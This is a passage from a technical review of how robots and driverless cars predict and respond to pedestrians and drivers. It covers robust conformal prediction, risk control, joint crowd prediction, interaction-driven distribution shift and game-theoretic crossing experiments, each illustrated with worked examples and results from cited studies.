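If conditions change after calibration, prediction errors may be larger than the ones used to set the radius. *Robust conformal prediction* adds a margin to cover a shift up to a stated size $r$. The shift can be measured as the most that any error needs to change to turn the old collection of errors into the new one, in which case the margin is $r$. If the calibrated radius is 0.8 metres and errors may have grown by up to 0.2 metres, the new radius is 1 metre.

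A margin that covers every possible condition would be huge. Rahaman and colleagues reduce it by training a generative model to produce the errors a predictor would make under different conditions, such as light or heavy traffic. The machine measures the current condition, generates matching errors and calculates the radius from them. The margin then only has to cover the difference between the generated errors and the real ones.

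The guarantee still depends on knowing how large that difference is, which Rahaman and colleagues state is impossible without some prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few real encounters in the new condition, or calculate an upper limit from how well the generative model performs on held-out data. For a condition with no data, they rely on the most similar conditions. That is reasonable for traffic a little heavier than before, but it offers little protection against behaviour unlike anything in the data.

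Researchers tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to avoid two others whose speeds and destinations had changed since calibration. When the vehicle planned its whole route in advance with the old calibration, it often violated the safety distance. Using generated errors without a margin also led to violations. With the margin, the predictions met their 90% target in all ten test conditions, including five that the generative model had not trained on, and the vehicle almost always stayed safe.

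The method required extra space and time. Safety was near-perfect when the target was only 90%, which suggests that the regions were larger than necessary, although a person or vehicle can leave its region without a collision. Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without the generated errors and up to half a second with them, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 7 metres. The simulated vehicles followed a fixed algorithm, so the test provides little evidence about how people behave. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the machine itself to future work.

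### Controlling the size of errors

Ordinary conformal prediction limits how often errors exceed a margin. *Conformal risk control* can instead limit the average amount by which they exceed it. With a margin of 0.5, errors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 exceed it by 0, 0.1 and 0.4, an average of about 0.17. If that average is above the limit, the margin has to be larger.

Gonzales and colleagues apply this to a robot that is meant to stay at least 1 metre from people. Every tenth of a second, a safety filter makes the smallest change to the robot's planned movement that keeps the distance from shrinking too fast. The filter relies on a forecast of the person's next movement, so it needs a margin for errors in that forecast. A small neural network selects the margin to suit the situation.

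The method allows for gradual change by giving recent data more weight. Its guarantee includes a term for how far the data are from exchangeable, which Gonzales and colleagues say is difficult to compute in practice. They expect it to be small if behaviour changes slowly. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the size of the shift, and a sudden change after the robot goes into use could make the guarantee worthless.

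Turning a limit on the average into a probability also requires more space. If errors exceed the margin by 0.01 on average, they can exceed it by more than 1 in at most 1% of cases. By the paper's formula, a 99% guarantee would therefore need an extra margin of 1 in the units of the filter's safety score. The required distance of 1 metre contributes the same amount to that score.

The researchers simulated 100 head-on meetings with one person and 500 journeys through crowds, using a model trained on recordings of pedestrians for the crowds:

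| Safety filter | Collisions, one person | Reached goal, one person | Collisions, crowd | Reached goal, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for forecast errors | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin adapts to the situation | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin prevented most collisions, but the robot reached its goal less often than with no margin. The fixed margin was much more restrictive and still led to more collisions in the crowd, so a more cautious filter is not always safer.

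The robot did not exactly meet its target of 99% safety. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to errors in the network that selects the margin, and acknowledge that they cannot fully guarantee safety in practice. The target also applies to each time step, not to a whole journey. A head-on meeting lasted 80 steps. If each had an independent 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all 80 were safe would be only

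$$0.99^{80} \approx 45\%.$$

Real steps are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher, but the target does not promise 99% for the whole meeting.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

*Distributionally robust control* allows for errors in the probabilities a machine has learned. The planner considers every set of probabilities within a certain distance of the learned ones and plans for the worst of them. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to cover errors caused by too little data, but its method does not cover a move to a new population.

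The number of samples determines how much distance the machine must allow between the learned and true probabilities, which Börve and colleagues measure by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the machine has learned that a person will drive on with a probability of 20%. With a 5% allowance for an unlucky sample, the paper's formula requires the machine to consider probabilities up to about 55% after a million observations, and up to about 34% after a billion. Even then, the formula guarantees only a 67% chance after a million observations, and a 90% chance after a billion, that the true probabilities are within this distance. It gives no guarantee with 1,000 observations.

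In the simulation, an automated vehicle and a person's vehicle each approached a crossing at 20 km/h from 15 metres away. The person would either brake or drive on, and the planner could accept up to a 10% chance of coming too close. The cost in the table combines departures from the desired speed with acceleration and braking:

| Planner | Cost | Automated vehicle crosses first | Came too close |
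|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for every modelled decision | 188.6 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Robust, 1,000 samples | 45.3 | 50.0% | About 0% |
| Robust, 1 million samples | 30.5 | 50.3% | 0.12% |
| Robust, 1 billion samples | 24.4 | 55.9% | 1.2% |
| Knows the true probabilities | 18.9 | 58.8% | 2.9% |

The robust planner was much less cautious than one that allowed for every decision in the model, and it stayed far below the 10% limit. But even with a billion samples, its cost was 29% higher than with the true probabilities. Börve and colleagues suggest that their formulas may be too conservative. The good result with 1,000 samples supports this, since the formula could not have guaranteed that result.

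The theory has a more basic limit because it assumes that the learned model can represent the person's true behaviour. It also assumes that the machine already has correct models of how the person brakes and how they drive on, and only has to learn how often they do each. These assumptions rule out misspecification, so the guarantee does not cover a person who swerves.

### When no action passes the check

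Another option is to adjust the size of the forecast region while the machine is in use. In a simple version, the machine updates the radius $q$ after each observation:

$$q_{\text{new}} = q_{\text{old}} + \eta \times (\text{miss} - \delta)$$

Here "miss" is 1 if the person left the region and 0 if they stayed inside it. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$ metres, the radius grows by 9.5 centimetres after each miss and shrinks by half a centimetre otherwise. In the long run, people leave the region about 5% of the time, because otherwise the radius would keep growing or shrinking. This method doesn't require an estimate of the shift. But people could stay inside the region for hours in a quiet corridor and then leave it several times in a row when a crowd arrives.

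The region can also grow until the machine has nowhere to go. The guarantee that Rahaman and colleagues prove assumes that the planner can find a safe path at every step. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, drop this assumption. Their robot first plans an efficient path that may cut into the regions, then checks it against them. If the path fails, the robot checks alternatives such as slowing down, turning or stopping. If all of them fail, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action. Over a long period, the share of steps on which the robot is too close to someone is at most

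$$\delta + r_T + \text{share with an untracked person} + \text{share with no certified action}.$$

If $\delta$ is 5% and the robot loses track of someone on 3% of steps and has no certified action on 10%, the limit is 18% before adding $r_T$. That term shrinks towards zero very slowly. If the tuning constant in its formula is 1, it still adds 17 percentage points after 10,000 updates. The guarantee is weakest in dense crowds, where the robot is most likely to lose track of people and run out of certified actions.

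Crowds enlarge the regions as well, because the method combines everyone's errors into one score. If the forecasts for 12 people are each off by 0.3 metres, the score is $0.3\sqrt{12}$, or about 1 metre, and the robot has to allow for an error that large in each person's forecast.

Guo and colleagues compared their robot with one that had to obey adaptive regions strictly. In simulations with eight people walking towards the robot, the strict version took about 102 seconds and never reached its goal within the time limit, while theirs took 39 seconds and succeeded in nine runs out of ten. In a separate test with people walking in all directions, the strict version reached its goal in 20% of runs and collided in 10%, while theirs always reached its goal but collided in 20%. With so few runs, the difference in collisions could easily be due to chance.

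## How should a machine plan when its own actions change what people do?

Robots often run out of room in crowds if they avoid every place a person might be, partly because they predict how people will move as if no robot were there. Pedestrians make room for each other, and often for a robot, so the free space ahead depends partly on what the robot does. A robot that ignores this may stop when it could have got through, but one that relies on people to move may hit someone who doesn't.

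### The freezing robot problem

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the first of these failures in 2010 and called it the *freezing robot problem*. Trautman explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) that once a crowd is complicated enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although there is usually a way through.

One cause of freezing is that forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look. Suppose the robot forecasts each person's position as a circle whose radius grows by half a metre per second, and two people 3 metres apart are walking towards it. After 3 seconds the circles touch, so the forecast contains no gap, although the people are still 3 metres apart. Some researchers tried to prevent freezing with better models of each individual, which keep the circles small.

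Trautman argues that this is not enough, because a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person is going to walk. Suppose people are walking side by side towards a robot 60 cm wide, with 50 cm gaps between them. The robot does not fit through any gap, but if the two people beside a gap each moved over by 10 cm, the gap would be 70 cm wide and the robot could pass. A forecast that the gaps will stay 50 cm wide is accurate only if people do not make room for the robot. In one of Trautman's test runs, a robot drove into a wall while trying to make way for people.

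### Predicting people and the robot together

Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, repeat the original objection to the obvious remedy of assuming that people will give way to whatever path the robot chooses. Such a robot in effect assumes that it controls the crowd, which would make it aggressive and potentially dangerous.

Trautman and Krause instead treat the robot as one more member of the crowd. The model starts with a probability distribution over paths for each person and for the robot, then combines them:

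$$p(f^R, f \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f^R, f)\prod_i p(f^i \mid z)$$

Here $f^R$ is the robot's path, $f$ is everyone else's paths, and $z$ is the measurements so far. The product runs over the robot and all the people, and $Z$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The factor $\psi$ makes a combination of paths less probable if any two come close together. For two walkers a distance $d$ apart at a given moment, it contributes $1 - \alpha e^{-d/2h^2}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect and $h$ its range. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, measures again and repeats.

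Suppose a robot and a person are walking straight at each other and need 60 cm between their centres to pass. Both prefer to go straight, and a sidestep of $x$ metres has a relative probability of $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$ with $\sigma = 0.3$. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and $h^2 = 0.1$, the model compares these outcomes at the moment they pass:

| Outcome | From their preferences | From their distance | Product |
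|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Only the robot sidesteps, by 60 cm | 0.135 | 0.951 | 0.129 |
| Each sidesteps by 30 cm | 0.368 | 0.951 | 0.350 |

Sharing the effort is the most probable outcome, so the robot moves 30 cm and leaves the other 30 cm to the person.

The robot's share depends on the flexibility assigned to the person in the model. If $\sigma$ is 0.6 for the person and still 0.3 for the robot, the most probable way to make 60 cm of room is for the robot to move 12 cm and the person 48 cm. If the person is reading a phone and does not move, the robot is 48 cm short. Trautman and Patel conclude that misjudging people's flexibility makes a robot either too aggressive or too cautious. Frequent replanning helps only if the robot detects in time that the person has not moved.

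### Tests in a cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested joint prediction in a university cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). A wheeled robot about the size of a human torso had to travel 6 metres through a 20 m² area between the food counters. In 488 runs over about three months, they compared a planner that predicted each person separately with two versions of the joint model, one of which allowed each diner several possible goals.

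A run counted as unsafe if the robot could not get through the crowd without a collision. The researchers could not let the robot actually hit anyone, so these are not counts of people it hit. Trautman and Patel reproduce the results:

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Joint model, one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Joint model, several goals per person | 108 | 19% |

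The overall figures exaggerate the benefit somewhat, because the planner with several goals made more of its runs in thin crowds than the separate planner did. The researchers also counted unsafe runs within bands of crowd density. Going by its rate in each band, the planner with several goals would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs, instead of 19%, if it had met the same crowds as the separate planner. That is still half the separate planner's rate, so joint prediction probably did help. However, all five runs by the planner with several goals in the two densest bands were unsafe.

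The test has two other limits as evidence about robots working alone. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how diners behaved. People steering the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density, although the paper describes the best planner's performance as comparable to theirs.

Trautman and colleagues' method assumes that its predictions of people are correct, though they acknowledge that "presumably, this is untrue". Their cafeteria results show that diners cooperated often enough for the assumption to be useful there. People elsewhere may cooperate less, like the Michigan participants who left most of the collision avoidance to Stratton and colleagues' robot.

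### Cars that plan to influence drivers

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, let a car choose its actions for their effect on another driver. The driver's goals come from a reward function $R_H$, which the researchers learned from examples of driving. For each plan $u_R$ open to the car, the model works out the driver's best response, and the car then picks the plan that turns out best given that response:

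$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H)$$

The method produced tactics that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver so that the driver would slow down. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get a hesitant driver to go first.

These two tactics carry different risks. If the driver at the intersection ignores the signal, both cars keep waiting, but if the driver behind the merging car does not brake, the two cars may collide.

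A later paper by Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, examines how far a driver can depart from the learned model before a plan becomes unsafe. Suppose the driver's real reward for any action differs from the learned reward by at most $\delta$. The real reward could then be $\delta$ lower than the learned reward for the action the model ranks best, and $\delta$ higher for another action, so the driver might choose any action whose learned reward is within $2\delta$ of the best. The method searches these actions for one that breaks a safety rule.

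For example, suppose the learned rewards are 10 for braking, 9.4 for keeping the same speed and 7 for accelerating, and that a merge is safe only if the driver brakes. The reward for keeping the same speed is 0.6 below the reward for braking, so the plan could fail once $\delta$ reaches 0.3. If $\delta$ is smaller, the driver will brake and the merge is safe.

This is useful for comparing plans, because a plan that tolerates a $\delta$ of 2 depends much less on the driver model than one that tolerates 0.3. But engineers still need to know how large $\delta$ is for real drivers. A driver who has not seen the merging car may behave as if it were not there, and a small $\delta$ does not cover that behaviour.

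A machine can also invite cooperation without depending on it, by keeping a safe alternative available until the person responds. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s and braking at 0.5 m/s² stops within 25 cm, so it can move towards a closed gap, see whether people make room, and stop if they don't. A car at 50 km/h needs far more room to stop, so it has to find out much earlier whether the other driver will yield.

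### When both sides predict each other

People also try to predict the machine, so each side's best action depends on what it expects of the other. Winfield's corridor robots, which sometimes sidestepped into each other's way, are a simple case. *The pedestrian experiment* (Winfield, Robohub, 2018) reports that in simulated meetings the robots usually passed without trouble, but blocked each other repeatedly in 10–20% of trials. In one trial, each robot turned five times before they got past each other.

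Better sensors would not help, since each robot already detects where the other is and mispredicts only where it will turn. Winfield had not worked out how the robots eventually got past each other, though their starting directions were somewhat random. A shared rule, such as always passing on the right, would prevent most of these encounters between robots, but a robot cannot count on every pedestrian to follow one.

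### Estimating who will react

A robot could rely on cooperation only from people who seem to be cooperating. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) try this in *Learning When to Adapt* by estimating whether each person nearby is a *reactive pedestrian*, someone who takes the robot into account when moving.

They first trained a cautious navigation network in simulated crowds that ignored the robot, then froze it and trained a small add-on in crowds that reacted to the robot. The add-on has about 3,500 adjustable numbers, compared with 2.5 million in the main network. A setting $\kappa$ controls how strongly the add-on changes the robot's behaviour, from 0 (fully cautious) to 1 (fully reliant on cooperation).

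A second network watches about two seconds of each person's movement and outputs a probability $b_i$ that they are reactive. The robot then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to people who are close and in front:

$$\kappa \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{5}\right)\cos\frac{\theta_i}{2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance in metres and $\theta_i$ the angle from the robot's heading. People more than 5 metres away get no weight. Suppose one person is 1 metre straight ahead with a 10% probability of being reactive, and another is 4 metres directly to the side with a 90% probability. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.14, so $\kappa$ is about 0.22 and the robot stays fairly cautious. A plain average would give 0.5.

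The researchers tested this with 20 simulated pedestrians in a 12-metre square, using 1,250 runs for each kind of crowd. The table shows how often the robot collided, with its average path length in successful runs:

| Navigation policy | No one reacts | Half react | Everyone reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on people who do not react | 2.8% (16.5 m) | 1.4% (16.6 m) | 0% (16.2 m) |
| Trained on people who react | 40.5% (11.6 m) | 17.6% (11.3 m) | 0.8% (10.7 m) |
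| Trained on all kinds of crowd | 7.8% (15.1 m) | 3.2% (14.6 m) | 0.2% (13.9 m) |
| Adjusts to each person | 4.5% (15.8 m) | 3.9% (13.6 m) | 0.7% (11.0 m) |

The second row shows the danger of relying on cooperation. The policy that collided in fewer than 1% of runs when people reacted to it collided in about 40% when nobody did. The adaptive policy avoided most of those collisions, and when people did react, it took much shorter paths than the cautious policy.

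But it was less safe than the cautious policy in every kind of crowd. In the crowd where half the people reacted, it saved about 3 seconds per run but had 2.6 more collisions per 100 runs. That is one extra collision for just under two minutes saved, which is too little time to justify the risk if a collision could injure someone. Better estimates would remove only part of the difference. In that crowd, the robot collided in 3.9% of runs using its own estimates, and in 3.3% when the researchers told it which pedestrians reacted. The cautious policy collided in 1.4%.

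The estimates were right 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.2% for an earlier Bayesian method that also received each pedestrian's goal. Accuracy fell to 77.1% when each person had a 5% chance, every quarter of a second, of switching between reacting and not reacting. The chance of going two seconds without a switch is $0.95^8$, or 66%, which means much of what the robot had observed about a person was soon out of date.

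The researchers also tested the estimator on recordings of real pedestrians near a moving robot, where annotators had labelled 59 people as avoiding the robot and 149 as neutral. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates for the two groups, was 73.0%, against 68.8% for the Bayesian method and 50% for guessing. If the estimator is right about 73% of each group, then among 100 such pedestrians it would classify about 40 as avoiding the robot, but about 19 of those, nearly half, would be ignoring it.

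In trials with a physical robot, Santjoko and colleagues told the robot which pedestrians were reactive, so the trials did not test the estimator. Each policy had 30 measured runs with virtual pedestrians. The adaptive policy succeeded in all 30, and the policy trained on reactive people succeeded in 23. The researchers also demonstrated the robot with real people, whom they instructed either to yield or to keep walking. These trials show that the dial can work on a real robot when its information is correct. The researchers plan to test the estimator on the robot later, perhaps adding body orientation and gaze as clues.

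### Why interaction breaks conformal guarantees

Conformal guarantees hold only if the next encounter is like the ones used for calibration. Interaction-driven shift, in which the machine's actions change how people behave, undermines this condition. Developers measure prediction errors while the machine follows one policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. They then add a safety margin based on those errors, which changes the policy. People respond to the new policy, so the earlier measurements may no longer show how far off the predictions are.

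Suppose pedestrians swerve when a robot passes close, and the human model leaves this out. If the robot adds a margin of $r$ metres to its forecasts, it passes farther away and people swerve less. Say the margin needed to contain 95% of errors is

$$T(r) = 1.2 - 0.5r.$$

When the robot keeps no margin, the developers measure errors of 1.2 metres, so they set the margin to 1.2 metres. People then swerve less, and the measured error falls to 0.6 metres. If the developers cut the margin to 0.6 metres, the robot passes closer again and the required margin rises to 0.9 metres. The 0.6-metre margin is then too small, although it was correctly calibrated for the robot's previous policy.

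If the developers keep recalibrating, the margin goes from 0.9 to 0.75 to 0.825 and eventually settles at 0.8, where the errors people produce match the margin in use. It settles because each change in the margin causes an opposite change only half as large. If people responded three times as strongly, with $T(r) = 2 - 1.5r$, the errors would still match the margin at 0.8, but each recalibration would move any other margin further from that value. Starting from 0.9, it would go to 0.65, then 1.025, then 0.46.

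### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, prove a general version of this condition for a machine that repeatedly drives, measures errors and updates its margins. The process settles if

$$L_{\text{plan}} \times L_{\text{cal}} < 1.$$

$L_{\text{plan}}$ is the most that the behaviour of everyone in the encounter can change per unit of change in the margins. $L_{\text{cal}}$ is the most that the calibrated margins can change per unit of change in that behaviour. The machine moves only part of the way to each new margin, which can help the margin settle. In the unstable example, moving halfway each time takes the margin from 0.9 to 0.775 and then to about 0.81, and it settles.

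They tested the method in simulations with two or three vehicles that avoid each other. "Outside region" in the table is the share of predictions for which the other vehicle left its forecast region. The target was at most 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three:

| Method | Outside region, two vehicles | Collisions, two vehicles | Outside region, three vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
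| Calibrate once | 0.3% | 0% | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Recalibrate repeatedly | 12.4% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Recalibrate and retrain the predictor | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

Calibrating once made the forecast regions needlessly large with two vehicles and much too small with three. Interaction can therefore cause errors in either direction, so a developer cannot correct for it just by enlarging the regions. Repeated calibration brought the error rate much closer to the target, though with three vehicles it still slightly exceeded 10% unless the researchers also retrained the predictor.

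The three-vehicle test also shows that a process can look settled when it is not. The margins were changing little after four rounds, which met the stopping rule. When the researchers let the process continue without retraining, the margins began to change again.

### Simulating the response before acting

In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the robot recalibrates in simulation while it is moving. It makes a plan and simulates how the people around it would react to that plan. It then measures its predictor's errors on the simulated people, sets margins from those errors and plans again. In the experiments, it repeated this up to ten times before acting.

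If the process settles, so that another round would not change how people behave, the chance of avoiding everyone over the whole forecast is at least

$$1 - \alpha N T,$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowed failure rate, $N$ the number of people and $T$ the number of steps. The experiments used $\alpha = 5\%$ and five steps. For one person that guarantees 75%, but for ten people the formula gives −150%, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee 95% with ten people, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.1%, and the margins would be much larger.

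In simulated crowds of ten, people stayed within the margins for the whole forecast 93% of the time, compared with 85% when the researchers had calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot. But the more accurate margins made no measurable difference to collisions in this test. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 99 for the simpler method.

### Adding a margin for the change of policy

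Binny and Dixit's guarantee applies only once the process has settled. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want each policy to be safe along the way. Before changing the policy, they add the largest effect that the change could have on people:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|$$

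Here $q$ is the margin calibrated under the old policy. The number $\kappa$ (unrelated to the dial in Santjoko and colleagues' robot) is the most that people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the margin. The new margin appears on both sides because a bigger change in policy needs a bigger allowance. When the margin is shrinking, the solution is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa r_{\text{old}}}{1 + \kappa}.$$

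If the old margin is 2 metres, the calibrated value is 0.8 metres and $\kappa$ is 0.25, the new margin is 1.04 metres. The machine has to start with a margin that is already safe. It then moves to a smaller one in steps.

This version of the method requires $\kappa$ to be below 1 to keep each step safe. The proof that the margins settle requires $\kappa$ to be below 1/3, because each round multiplies the bound on the remaining error by $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$. This factor is about 0.67 at $\kappa = 0.25$, so the bound shrinks, but it is 3 at $\kappa = 0.6$, so the bound grows.

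In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the margin shrank and settled at about 0.78 metres, and the system met its 90% safety target throughout. When the researchers recalibrated without the extra allowance, almost no pedestrians stayed inside their regions in the early rounds. Calibrating only once, on pedestrians who did not react, gave a margin of about 0.54 metres, and almost no pedestrians stayed within that margin either.

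A second test used one quadcopter among five others and set $\kappa$ to 0.6, so the proof that the margins settle did not apply. The margins still shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and there were no collisions. But the simpler methods had no collisions either, because the other quadcopters were already good at avoiding everyone, so the test shows a gain in efficiency but not in safety.

Finding $\kappa$ is the difficult part for pedestrians. It depends on how strongly people can react, and the method assumes that a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in a person's path. That may be false at a kerb. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the next car is at least 4 seconds away and waits otherwise. If a slight change in speed brings the car from 4.0 seconds away to 3.9, the pedestrian stays on the kerb instead of being 2.8 metres into the road two seconds later. A realistic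 value of $\kappa$ would then be far above 1, and the guarantee would not apply.

The method also needs a lot of data. Each round of the pedestrian test used 1,000 simulated encounters, all under the same fixed plan. Collecting that many with real pedestrians would take a long time, and the pedestrians might change their habits meanwhile as they learn how the car behaves.

### Dependence on simulated people

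The experiments tested all three repairs on simulated people or vehicles, so a model of human behaviour determined every reaction. This matters most for Huang and colleagues, whose robot also sets its margins from simulated reactions. The simulated people followed ORCA, a standard algorithm for avoiding collisions, both in the tests and in the robot's own simulations. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why one round of recalibration worked about as well as ten, and they expect real people to require more rounds. If real people react in ways that ORCA cannot represent, extra rounds would only fit the margins more closely to the wrong behaviour.

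SARL, a learned navigation policy, had no collisions in simulation, according to its developers. Trautman and Patel tested it among recorded pedestrians, and in 17% of runs it came closer to someone than any two people in the recording had come to each other. They blame the simulation, in which people are too willing to move aside. Their own test has the opposite fault, because recorded pedestrians cannot move aside at all.

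Developers can use both kinds of test to measure how much a robot depends on cooperation. Santjoko and colleagues' policy trained on reactive people collided in 0.8% of runs when everyone made room and 40.5% when no one did, so its safety came almost entirely from other people getting out of its way. The figures for their cautious policy were 0% and 2.8%. A small gap between the two rates is better evidence of safety around real people than a low rate in either test alone, because the result depends less on correctly guessing how people will react.

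## What happens when people learn how the machine behaves?

Someone who meets a driverless taxi for the first time can only guess whether it will stop for them. After a hundred meetings, they may be sure that it will and start crossing at moments when they used to wait. People already learn the habits of human drivers in this way. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts residents of Rome, who cross busy streets calmly, with tourists, who hesitate and then dash. As people learn a machine's habits, their own behaviour changes over weeks or months. This interaction-driven shift can make a model of human behaviour wrong even if it was accurate when the machine was new.

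### The game of chicken

In the game of *chicken*, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A pedestrian and a car play a version of it when both want to use the same piece of road. Suppose waiting costs the pedestrian 1 unit and a crash costs 100:

| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0 | −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1 | −1 |

If the car yields with probability $p$, stepping out costs $100(1-p)$ on average. It is better than waiting when

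$$100(1-p) < 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 99\%.$$

If people know that a car always yields, they have no reason to wait for it, but learning this from experience takes time. Suppose a pedestrian estimates the chance of a car yielding from past encounters, plus one imaginary case in which the car yields and one in which it drives on. The estimate would pass 99% only after 99 cars in a row had yielded. At five encounters a day that takes about 20 days, so an experiment lasting one afternoon would not detect the change in behaviour.

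*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) uses the game of chicken to predict how driverless cars will affect cities. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, even when they have the right of way, because a driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car is neither, and it obeys the law. As long as it has enough distance to brake, people can cross in front of it "with impunity". Cyclists and other cars can do the same. Millard-Ball says that being a passenger would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" (UC Santa Cruz, *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*). Traffic in dense city centres would slow down, and some people would walk or cycle instead.

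Planners could respond by fencing off the road and fining people who cross illegally, or by reserving central streets for pedestrians. Millard-Ball does not treat the change as purely bad, with good reason. At many crosswalks pedestrians already have priority in law but not in practice, and a car that reliably stops lets them use it.

### Would people really step out?

The argument depends heavily on how much worse a crash is than waiting. If being hit is as bad as a million waits, stepping out is worthwhile only if the car fails to stop less than once in a million times. Someone who thinks a driverless car might fail to stop for one pedestrian in 100,000 is still better off waiting. But people can usually avoid this gamble by putting one foot on the road, watching whether the car slows, and stepping back if it doesn't.

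Human drivers will also share the road for a long time. Millard-Ball's paper acknowledges, according to The Drive, that pedestrians may not know which cars are driverless. Suppose driverless cars always yield to someone who steps out and human drivers do so 90% of the time. A pedestrian who cannot tell them apart and wants a better than 99% chance that a car will yield should wait until more than 90% of cars are driverless. This objection is weaker for today's robotaxis, because the conspicuous sensors on their roofs make them easier to recognise.

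When people decide whether to cross in front of a driverless car, habit may matter more than calculation. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) covers 31 experiments published up to 2020. In one, people tended to judge gaps between driverless cars by the rule they already used for ordinary traffic. Another found no difference in people's intention to cross, although those who recognised that the vehicle drove itself trusted it more. Surveys suggest otherwise. In one listed in *Wait or cross?* (2026), 493 people in Australia expressed a significantly higher intention to cross in risky situations in front of driverless cars than in front of human drivers. Both kinds of evidence can be right, because questionnaires record what people expect to do, while short headset sessions mostly record what they are used to doing.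 Neither method follows people long enough for a new habit to form.

Jaywalking laws may deter some people from stepping in front of robotaxis, but less than they used to in parts of the US. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece, lists Virginia, Denver, California and New York City among the places that have decriminalised jaywalking since 2020.

### Pedestrians against a real vehicle

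Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the game with 27 people and a small self-driving vehicle. Each person crossed in front of it 20 times. The experiment used a theory called *Sequential Chicken*, which treats an encounter as a series of quick decisions:

1. At each turn, the pedestrian and the car choose at the same moment whether to go fast or slow.
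2. If one slows and the other does not, the contest is over and the faster one passes first.
3. If both make the same choice, they are still on course to collide, and they choose again from closer up.

Working backwards from the collision shows that each side's best strategy is partly random. Each side becomes more likely to slow down as the two get closer, but there is always a small chance that neither will, which deters both from pushing ahead every time.

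The vehicle followed this strategy, choosing between full speed and half speed every half second in which a collision was possible, on the assumption that a collision was as bad for each side as a 100-second delay. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 m/s, and participants had to put a foot on every floor tile, which made them walk about 3.5 times slower than normal. A passenger held down a switch and could stop the vehicle instantly by letting go.

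The pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide in 572 of the 5,773 moments recorded. Almost no pedestrians had yielded at 4 metres from the collision point, but nearly all had yielded before they reached it, even if the vehicle had not slowed. The theory's curve closely matched this rise in yielding when Soni and Fox treated a collision as being as bad as a 3-second delay. In the simple game above, someone who treats a collision as a 3-second loss and a wait as a 1-second loss should step out once the chance that the car yields exceeds 67%.

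Nobody considers being hit by a real car only as bad as losing 3 seconds, and Soni and Fox offer several explanations for the low figure. The vehicle was too slow to do much harm, participants knew that the passenger could stop it, and the theory counts getting very close as a collision. The theory also fitted less well within the last metre, where it predicts that people yield about half the time at each decision, but participants almost always yielded.

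Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, but that figure is weak evidence of how bold they were. To produce more conflicts, the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each loss, which tends to even out wins and losses.

Three emergency stops may be the most telling result. The participants involved said they had deliberately tested the passenger with the switch and would have been less aggressive without that protection. Three incidents are very few, but they show people pushing harder because they knew something would save them. Soni and Fox also write, citing a 2019 video analysis, that pedestrians quickly learn to push in front of robots that always stop. Their own experiment does not test this, because they analysed all 20 crossings together instead of comparing early ones with late ones.

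### How people treat driverless cars and robots in public

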